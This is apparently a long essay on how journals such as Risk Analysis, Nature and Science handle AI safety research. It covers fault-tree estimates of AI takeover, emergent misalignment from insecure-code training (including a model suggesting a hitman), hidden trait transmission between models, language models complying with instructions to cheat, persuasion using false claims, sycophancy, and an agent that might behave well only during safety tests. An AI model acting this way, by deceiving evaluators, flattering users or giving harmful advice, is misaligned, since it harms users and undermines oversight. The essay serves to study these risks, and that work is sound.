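If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 6.5%. Halving any one of these six probabilities halves the result. A funder choosing between research on containment and research on safe goals can therefore compare how much each would reduce the probability it targets, without settling whether superintelligence is possible.

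But the conditions are probably not independent, since a developer in a hurry might neglect both containment and goals. Suppose half of developers are careful, with a 20% chance that containment fails and a 10% chance that the goals are unsafe. For the other half, the chances are 80% and 70%. The averages are still 50% and 40%, as in the table, but the chance that both problems occur rises from 20% to 29%, which is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ 2. The probability of catastrophe rises from 6.5% to 9.4%.

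The total reaches 13% in the extreme case where the goals are unsafe only when containment also fails, and it would be zero if unsafe goals and failed containment never occurred together. An analyst could therefore estimate all six probabilities correctly and still get the total badly wrong.

Lower in the tree, people can fail to make the AI's goals safe in any of five ways, joined by OR: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the developers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. If each independently had a 10% chance, the chance of failure would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

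Barrett and Baum were unsure about some of the gates themselves and labelled them "AND/OR?". One of these gates combines the failure of safety measures taken before the AI starts improving itself with the failure of those taken while it does. If either set would be enough, protection fails only if both sets fail, which is an AND gate. If both sets are necessary, protection fails if either set does, which is an OR gate. With a 40% chance of failure for each set, the AND gate gives 16% and the OR gate 64%. Replacing the table's 0.4 with these figures gives a total risk of 2.6% or 10.4%.

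Giving the two gates equal weight would again produce 6.5%, which neither side believes. In *Risk Analysis* (2026), Louis Anthony Cox warned that averaging experts' probabilities can distort important differences in their beliefs about causes. He proposes comparing the experts' causal models to see whether they can be reconciled. In one of his examples, the models of whether formaldehyde causes leukaemia can't be. For superintelligence, a reader would learn more from seeing both 2.6% and 10.4% than from seeing their average.

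### *Risk Analysis* in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 *Risk Analysis* published a special issue on AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, introduces the issue's 14 articles. Only one is about an AI takeover. Other topics include the hazards of a cloakroom run by robots and the use of AI to predict accidents at sea.

The takeover article is by Seth Baum, co-author of the fault tree. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, took seven characteristics from earlier theory and compared them with published evidence about the language models of the time. Six are abilities: increasing its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and being economically productive. The seventh is having dangerous goals. His simplified formula is

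*R* = *P*<sub>T</sub>(C₁, …, C₆) × *P*<sub>K</sub>(C₇)

where *R* is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, *P*<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. Baum did not simply multiply the six abilities together, because they affect each other. An AI that is good at manipulating people, for example, can trick them into revealing passwords, which makes it better at hacking.

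Baum found some evidence of all six abilities but large gaps in most of them, especially in planning. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order, it produced "We need both to survive". Baum concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, to be able to take over. He recommended watching for changes in the seven characteristics and being ready to take stricter measures, such as halting development.

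Baum's text dates from July 2024, and its description of what models can do is now badly out of date, so his comparison needs repeating with current models. He wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if language models were doing most of the cutting-edge research on language models. By August 2026, AI agents were running alignment experiments on other models. This is the kind of change Baum wanted people to watch for, though it does not show that current models could take over.

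Other articles cover narrower dangers. In the same special issue, Osman and El-Gendy used a model of the world economy to simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on trade and showed how the damage could spread between regions and industries. In *Risk Analysis* (2025), Matthew Walsh used invented scenarios to try out a quantitative and a qualitative framework for judging how AI changes the threat of deliberate biological attacks. He concluded that assessment methods must keep pace with AI in the life sciences. The March 2026 issue includes a study of AI in carbon trading that uses attack trees, which map the routes an attacker could take.

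Some newer models of AI catastrophe are in preprints. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks from hazard to harm, including both sudden and gradual loss of control. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that such analysis is limited mainly because nobody can list all the possible catastrophes. Barrett and Baum added branches labelled "other" for unknown events, but there is no good way to quantify them.

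One way around this is to ask experts for the numbers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are. However, $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence of how likely extinction is. Baum doubted that experts could help much with the most extreme risks, because perhaps no one has expert knowledge of how likely a takeover is. The JAIR survey's results depended on how its questions were worded, which supports his caution.

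### Do governments use this work?

Governments have asked for this kind of analysis. A 2022 US law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024) published that assessment. Walsh's article refers to a 2023 executive order that called for an assessment of how AI could increase biological risks. Here government demand influenced the research, which is easier to show than research influencing government.

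There is some evidence that the study of existential risk has influenced policy. Cremer and Kemp note that its ideas have entered reports by the UN Secretary-General, but the ideas may have arrived through books or personal contacts rather than journals. Officials can also go straight to preprints. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites two papers on catastrophic AI risk as preprints, and does the same for the International AI Safety Report, a large expert assessment. None of this shows that the safety report itself relies on risk journals.

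### Who can check the premises?

Referees who specialize in risk may not be able to judge a paper's assumptions about AI. Baum discusses the view that language models only recognize statistical patterns and may lack any understanding of the world. A referee trained in reactor safety could check what follows from this view, but probably not whether it is true. Baum also warned that AI researchers often publish without peer review, so some of his evidence may never have been reviewed.

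A review of the wider literature on existential risk from AI, which the research group Human-IST (2026) announced in February, raises similar doubts. It finds that the research mostly describes AI in speculative and humanlike terms, and calls for more attention to how companies and institutions actually use AI.

Editors can reduce the problem by involving people who know the technology. Cynthia Rudin, one of the four editors of the *Risk Analysis* special issue, is a machine learning researcher. Baum also presented both sides of the dispute about what language models could become and told readers not to rely heavily on any one expert's opinion.

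AI specialists can miss mistakes too. Barrett and Baum's fault tree appeared in an AI journal, the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. They thank two anonymous reviewers and eleven other people, including well-known AI safety researchers, for comments on an earlier version. Yet their April 2016 manuscript contradicts itself about one of the gates. They write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they write that both must happen, which makes more sense because an AI that gets past one barrier still faces the other. If each barrier independently had a 50% chance of failing, containment would have a 75% chance of failing under the first version and 25% under the second. A risk analyst would probably have spotted this, so a paper of this kind needs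 at least one referee from each field.

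## What AI safety findings have Nature and Science published?

Unlike the risk and policy journals, *Nature* and *Science* are aimed at researchers in every field, and they get far more press coverage. Both have published AI safety research since 2024. Most of it reports unexpected behaviour in language models or in the people who use them.

### How the two journals choose

At JAIR or TMLR, the editor who handles a paper is a working researcher. *Nature* uses full-time staff editors with research experience and, according to Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence*, gives practising scientists no formal role in its decisions. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief describes the process in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021). A staff editor first judges how new the work is and whether the evidence supports the claims, then sends the papers that pass to two or three reviewers,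 or more if a paper spans several disciplines. The work must have "outstanding scientific importance" and a conclusion that interests readers from many fields, whereas TMLR requires only that some of its readers would be interested.

*Science* also rejects most papers before peer review. The Science and Humanity Lab traced 68,047 submissions from the 2010s. Editors rejected 20,755 immediately and another 35,447 after consulting a board of reviewing editors. The remaining 11,845 (17%) went to peer reviewers, and *Science* accepted 4,181, or 6% of all submissions and about a third of those reviewed.

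Reviewers and editors can see who wrote a paper. In a study of more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances*, the University of Vermont reports acceptance rates of 11.6% for corresponding authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for those at the least prestigious. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be accepted as papers with one to five. The researchers could not assess the quality of the manuscripts, so these gaps don't prove bias, but they are discouraging for an independent alignment researcher working alone.

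Articles are short, with most details in a methods section at the end or in supplementary files. Before publication, the journals send journalists copies under embargo, so reporters can prepare stories in advance but can't publish them until a set time, when many appear at once. *Nature* also commissions specialists to explain some papers in its News & Views section. For example, when *Nature* published the emergent misalignment paper in January 2026, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) provided a press release with a link to the commentary.

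News & Views pieces do not go through the peer review that research articles do. *Science* also has a Policy Forum for essays that argue for a policy, and its editors decide whether to send each one to outside reviewers. Those reviewers can judge an essay's reasoning but have no experiment to check.

### Models that learn from other models

Two of the *Nature* articles are about training language models on text that other models wrote. In July 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such training makes models forget rare things first and eventually produce text with little resemblance to the original, a process they called model collapse.

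If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of real text, and a model generates 1,000 words to train its successor, the chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the successor learns only from that sample, the word is lost for good. Over many generations, more and more rare words disappear this way.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

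Critics concentrated on this assumption about what happens to the old data. The idea had been circulating since 2023, and three months before the *Nature* article appeared, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that collapse does not occur if synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it. In a simple regression model, where *E* is the error after training on real data alone, the error after *n* generations is roughly

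replacing the data: *n* × *E*

accumulating the data: (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if developers replace the data and 1.63 times if they accumulate it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extended the result to other statistical models.

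*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reached a gloomier conclusion, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. A later survey, *Context Collapse* (2026), reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can be enough to stop a model from improving. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the papers use "collapse" in two senses. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether adding more data still reduces them. Errors could stop growing across generations even if more data no longer reduced them.

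*Position* (2025) separates the question of how data builds up over time from the question of how much of it is real. On the first question the critics have the better case, since developers have little reason to throw away text they already own. The *Nature* article is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to future models, though it shows why developers should keep their original data. In March 2025, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fixed a wrong symbol in the sentence that states the disputed assumption (*Author Correction*, 2025), but this did not settle the dispute.

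Synthetic data can also pass on unintended traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the outputs. The student named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

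The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. This time they also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Even so, almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Students that learned from the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

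The effect appeared reliably only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. This is evidence against a hidden reference to owls in the numbers, which any model should be able to pick up. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data will generally move in the same direction.

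The theorem covers one small training step, but the experiments used ten passes through the data. Preferences for some animals did not transmit in some models, for unknown reasons. The tasks were also much simpler than those at AI companies. Still, companies often train new models on the output of older ones, and the experiments show that filtering out bad content may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also look at where a model and its training data came from.

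### Cheating, persuasion and flattery

Other articles study how AI changes people's behaviour. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments for *Nature*. In the first ones, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported, so lying could bring them up to 25 cents more. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it:

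| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the program | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "accuracy" and "profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could do so without spelling it out. When they wrote instructions in ordinary language for the die-roll task, they were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other people. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the die-roll task and a tax game, while language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best to reduce cheating, but a developer would have to write a separate ban for every task. The models included GPT-4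 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, though the findings about how people give instructions should stay relevant for longer.

Both journals published work on political persuasion in December 2025. In *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that supported a leading candidate in a US, Canadian or Polish election (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). The chatbots shifted preferences more than video adverts typically do. *Nature* published the referees' reports in a *Peer Review File*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier research compared chatbots with adverts only indirectly, using effects from older studies. Nature Asia cautioned that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

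The *Science* article looked for what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 models on 707 political issues. The main comparisons, in percentage points of opinion change, were:

- Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
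- A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one.
- Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to a basic instruction to persuade.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4.

The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded and the less accurate it tended to be. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of both articles, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.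 But the participants were paid, and their conversations averaged nine minutes. Few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long.

Chatbots can also do harm by agreeing too much. In March 2026, *Science* published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models and 2,405 people. It tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models sided with the person posting in 51% of cases where the forum had voted against that person.

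In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher. This makes flattery hard to fix, because training a model on users' ratings may make it more flattering. The researchers asked people what they would do but didn't check whether they later apologized.

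### Detecting made-up answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting confabulations, which are wrong answers that change at random when someone repeats the question. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might name the right protein variant one time and the wrong one the next.

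The method is to ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The uncertainty score uses the same formula as Cullen and colleagues' measure of an agent's neutrality between long and short runs, with the share of answers in each group replacing the probability of each run length.

The uncertainty score for ten answers is 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.47 if nine agree and one differs, and 2.32 if they split into five pairs with different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues tested a slightly more elaborate version of this score on 30 combinations of models and tasks. When comparing a random wrong answer with a random right one, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for three other methods and 50% for guessing.

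A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times and score 0, and a model that lies consistently may also score 0. The method can also raise false alarms, as it did when some answers gave a full date and others only the year. It is useful for detecting one kind of error, but it is not the lie detector that Levinstein wrote about.

### Two policy essays

*Science* published two prominent policy essays on advanced AI in 2024. In one, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to prepare rules that would tighten automatically if AI reached certain levels of ability, and to make developers show that their systems are safe.

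"Regulating advanced artificial agents", by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, made the narrower proposal that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead, and should monitor the resources needed to make them. Such an agent might recognize a safety test and behave well until it was over, so passing the test would prove little. Regulators would therefore face the difficulty of deciding which agents are too capable without relying on tests of how they behave.

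An essay of a few pages is too short to explain in much detail how such rules would work. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, who studied Policy Forum articles, note that turning science into policy often requires understanding complicated legal and political institutions.

### What fits, and what doesn't?

Nearly all these research articles report an effect that might surprise a non-specialist but can be explained to them in one sentence. For example, training a model on numbers can make it favor owls, and people cheat more when a machine does it for them. The main exception is semantic entropy, a method for detecting made-up answers, but it addressed a well-known problem and applied to many models and subjects.

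*Nature* and *Science* can publish a negative result if it contradicts a popular fear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal tailoring, which had worried many people, adds little. A null result on a question few people had asked would be much harder to publish there. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that payoffs did not fall when people could secretly delegate decisions to a language model. Such findings rarely make headlines, and the paper appeared in neither journal, though that does not mean either one rejected it.

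The theory in Nature and Science mostly supports an experiment, as in the articles on model collapse and hidden traits. A proof about when an ideal agent accepts shutdown, or a slight improvement on last year's method, would interest too few readers. The JMLR paper on the theory of causal abstraction would be far too long for either journal.

The large number of articles about people is a little surprising, because CU Boulder's *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* (2026) reports that papers on politics, economics and other social issues were at a significant disadvantage at *Science* and *Science Advances*. However, those submissions date from 2015 to 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Other journals in the two families also publish articles about people. For instance, Glickman and Sharot showed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that repeated interaction with AI can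 amplify people's biases.

### Reach and its costs

The main reason to publish in these journals is to reach people who don't read machine learning papers, such as doctors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety check for medical use, and *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites the flattery study as direct support for treating sycophancy as a risk to mental health. Those readers might have found the preprints anyway, but they are more likely to notice a paper in *Nature* or *Science*.

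The persuasion and sycophancy articles each came out about five months after their preprints, not much longer than NeurIPS takes to decide. Most papers submitted to Nature and Science will be rejected, though, and their authors will then have to start again elsewhere.

Simplification is a bigger problem. According to the abstract of the sycophancy article, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) repeats the figure. The preprint gives a human rate of 39% on general advice questions and a gap of 47 percentage points, which puts the models at 86%. On the Reddit posts the gap was 51 points. The 49% seems to be the average of the two gaps, in percentage points. Most readers would take it as a relative increase, which would put the models at only about 58% on the general advice questions, so the figure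 makes the sycophancy sound milder than it was.

The opposite error is more common. The title "AI models collapse" is memorable, but the finding that keeping a tenth of the original data prevents most of the damage appears in the middle of the article. The embargo concentrates coverage on the day of publication, when reporters may have heard from a few outside experts but nobody has had time to repeat the experiments. Critics had already responded to the model collapse preprint, but someone who read only the *Nature* article would not have known.

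## What does journal review change in a safety paper, and what does it miss?

*Nature* has let authors publish their referees' reports since 2020, so readers can see what review changed in a paper. It now publishes them automatically for papers submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). *Nature* received an article on emergent misalignment two months before that date, and the researchers chose to publish the reports. The published file shows which criticisms led to new experiments and which ones the researchers resisted. One referee still had serious objections in the last report before *Nature* accepted the paper.

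### The experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file. The code in the answer copies the file but also lets anyone on the computer change the copy, with no comment to warn the user.

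After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user complained about their husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers asked eight selected questions many times and had an ordinary copy of GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned and threw out incoherent answers. By this measure, 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

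Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

The paper first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and a version of it was published at ICML that year. *Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April, accepted it on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026. Review and revision took 215 days, more than twice as long as ICML takes to reach a decision. During that time, other researchers found the same effect with other models and training data, and their results became part of the argument between the authors and the referees.

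### What the referees asked for

The *Peer Review File* for the article lists three referees, but Referee 3 only co-reviewed the paper with one of the others, so *Nature* had two separate reports.

Referee 1 liked the paper and found it very surprising that insecure code could make a model hostile to people, but thought the authors had not explained well why this mattered. They asked how emergent misalignment differs from data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and from goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its developers intended. They also asked the authors to say which hypothesis each experiment tested.

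Referee 1 noticed another omission. Most writing on AI risk, including Bostrom's 2012 article, is about machines that harm people as a means to some other goal, but some of the trained model's answers expressed pleasure in human suffering for its own sake. The authors agreed that this was interesting but did not feel confident enough to draw a strong conclusion, because they doubted that these models had goals at all.

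Referee 2 called the observations original "but of questionable significance". Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, and the experiments did not show whether the effect was a general property of language models or a quirk of code. The referee listed four major improvements they expected before acceptance, along with several smaller tests:

| Referee 2's request | Response from Betley and colleagues |
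|---|---|
| Show the effect in other subjects | Cited follow-up studies that used medical, financial and legal advice |
| Explain why it happens | Cited follow-up studies of models' internal activity |
| Test defences, or argue that none are possible | Declined, but summarized other researchers' tests |
| Drop the word "emergent" | Kept it, and later added a defence of it |
| Test lower temperatures | Ran the test |
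| Add controls to an experiment with numbers | Trained two sets of control models |
| Compare the AI judge with human judges | Reported only an informal check of their own |
| Use more test questions | Declined, and pointed to results on two existing benchmarks |
| Try harmless code with sinister vocabulary | Declined, because they had already filtered out such words |

The controls added to the number experiment improved the evidence most. Betley and colleagues had told GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy on the results, which often included numbers such as 666, and this copy also became misaligned. Without a control, training on any long list of numbers could have explained the misalignment. The new control models were trained on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with a harmless instruction or with none, and they showed almost no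 misalignment. Referee 2 had wanted to move the experiment to an appendix if it had no controls, but with them it became one of the main results in the published article.

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. The original tests used a temperature of 1, so the harmful answers could have been a side effect of randomness. In the new test, misalignment appeared at every temperature the researchers tried, with no clear pattern. In the next round, Referee 2 still asked why the effect only appeared at higher temperatures. The researchers replied that answers from language models often vary a lot, and did not mention that they had already run the experiment.

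### Follow-up studies as evidence

Betley and colleagues said they did not run experiments in new subjects because the paper was already long by *Nature*'s standards and other people had done the work since the preprint came out. One group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Referee 2 objected that these results were not in the paper. Betley and colleagues replied that the editor had told them citing the results was enough.

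This was a reasonable decision. Repeating published experiments would have delayed the article without teaching anyone much, and results from another team are better evidence than more results from the same one. The decision also meant that readers learned what had happened since the preprint, unlike readers of the model collapse article.

But the referees had not reviewed the follow-up studies. In the published article, Betley and colleagues cite four studies to show that other training data has the same effect. All four are preprints, and Betley and Owain Evans, who supervised the *Nature* project, co-wrote two of them. So a reader who trusts the general claim because it appeared in *Nature* is relying partly on work that, judging by the reference list, no journal or conference had accepted.

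The referees also missed a problem with how the authors used one of these studies. Referee 2 had asked whether the effect could occur in realistic conditions. The authors answered that Wang and colleagues had found "a form of emergent misalignment" in models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and that this should be enough. Earlier in the same reply, they had written that this training made models more deceptive but did not cause broad misalignment. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because emergent misalignment is supposed to be broad. Referee 2's next report did not mention the conflict. In the published article, the authors support the claim about cheating with a different study, one of the two they had helped write.

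### Acceptance over an objection

In the second round, Referee 1 recommended acceptance and took the amount of follow-up work as a sign that the finding was important. Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" and raised a new main objection. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Referee 2 argued that, given this result, it was no surprise that narrow training could switch off refusals in every subject.

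Betley and colleagues replied that refusals were a different issue. A model that stops refusing will help a malicious user, but emergent misalignment means giving harmful answers to innocent questions. They had already compared the two and found that models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. The reply is convincing because it rests on an experiment and not only on a definition.

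Even so, the objection seems to have improved the article. In the final discussion, Betley and colleagues cite the work on refusals as a precedent for their leading explanation, which is that one internal feature can drive many kinds of harmful behaviour.

Referee 2 had a stronger case about the name. "Emergence" means something different in the study of complex systems, and the referee warned the authors not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". The authors had first replied that it was too late to change the term because other papers were using it. They then added a better argument in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Machine learning researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and emergent misalignment is stronger in larger models.

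The effect is stronger in larger models, but it also appears in small ones. In the article, Betley and colleagues cite a study that found it in chat models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and a model at the bottom of that range is very small. They concede in the supplement that their definition strictly requires weak models to be incapable of the behaviour, which is difficult to show. The effect's name is therefore open to dispute, but that does much less harm than a false result would.

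The file contains no report from either referee after the authors' second reply. *Nature*'s editors had one favourable report and one unfavourable one, and sided with the favourable one. At TMLR, Referee 2's doubts about significance would not have counted against the paper.

### What changed, and what disappeared

Betley and colleagues present three sets of results in the article as going beyond their earlier work: the experiment with numbers, measurements taken during training, and tests on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or behave well. Referee 2's first report discusses all three, so they were already in the manuscript when it reached the referees and were not added in response to review.

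Apart from the new controls, review mainly changed the writing. The authors rewrote every section before the final version, partly to suit *Nature*'s format. They organized the results around hypotheses, as Referee 1 had asked, explained the difference between misuse by people and misalignment in the model, and added a discussion of possible remedies. These changes should make the paper easier to follow for readers outside the field.

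Some useful information did not survive the rewriting:

- **The preregistered questions.** Besides the eight selected questions, the manuscript included 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Misalignment was lower on these. Referee 2 put it at around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o, though the authors replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates. Neither the article nor its supplement includes the 48 questions.
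- **The temperature test.** The authors told the referees that they had added it to an appendix, but it is in neither the article nor the supplement.
- **The amount of bad data needed.** Wang and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless training examples to see how many harmful ones it took to cause misalignment. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues gave the thresholds as 75% for insecure code and 25% for bad medical advice. The article gives only the 75%.

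The last omission could mislead someone who trains models. In a set of 6,000 examples, the first threshold is 4,500 bad examples and the second is 1,500, so a hospital that read only the article might think it had a much larger margin of safety than it does.

The abstract is also easy to misread, even for a specialist. It names GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, and then reports misaligned answers "in as many as 50% of cases". That rate belongs to GPT-4.1, which the abstract does not mention. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, a collection of comments from outside experts, the language researcher Pablo Haya Coll attributed the 50% figure to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder.

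Other experts shared Referee 2's doubts about how much the effect matters in practice. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, who teaches at Toulouse Business School, told the same centre that the risk to ordinary users was low. He was more concerned about organizations that train models further or buy models that someone else has trained. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre NZ's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* thought the effect would rarely occur by accident, because training on harmless data almost never caused it. Betley and colleagues had largely agreed in their reply to Referee 2, saying the effect was unlikely in most realistic cases where people choose their training data carefully. In the article they give a milder caveat, that their tests may not predict whether a model could cause harm in practice.

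### DeepSeek-R1

A company that wants to publish a paper on its own model may have to tell referees things it would not otherwise disclose. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added detail about the model's safety and the kinds of data it was trained on, and described the model in less humanlike terms.

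Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) include a statement on ethics and safety in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a full safety report in the supplement. They warn that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. They rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. With the company's separate "risk control system", the rating rises to "superior".

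The higher rating does not apply to everyone who uses R1. Anyone can download the model, and by September 2025 people had done so 10.9 million times from the website Hugging Face alone. Someone who runs their own copy gets only moderate safety unless they add a similar system, and they can also train the safeguards away, as the paper acknowledges. The moderate rating is therefore more important for judging the effects of releasing the model.

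The referees could not verify everything DeepSeek told them. Some people at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure. He found the company's account plausible partly because of evidence from outside the manuscript, since other laboratories had obtained similar results with DeepSeek's method.

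Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve its methods. He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published commentary that criticizes the limited safety tests and the lack of openness about training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives some support to the criticism about data, scoring the company 0 for explaining how it acquired the data for its models.

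Even the changes in wording were incomplete. The published article still features an "aha moment", in which the model stops partway through its working and starts again, and the authors say this shows "the power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

The bigger limitation is that the article appeared eight months after DeepSeek released R1, so the referees could improve the public record but could not influence the decision to release the model or its initial safeguards. If a referee had found a serious danger in the summer of 2025, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

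### How many mistakes do referees catch?

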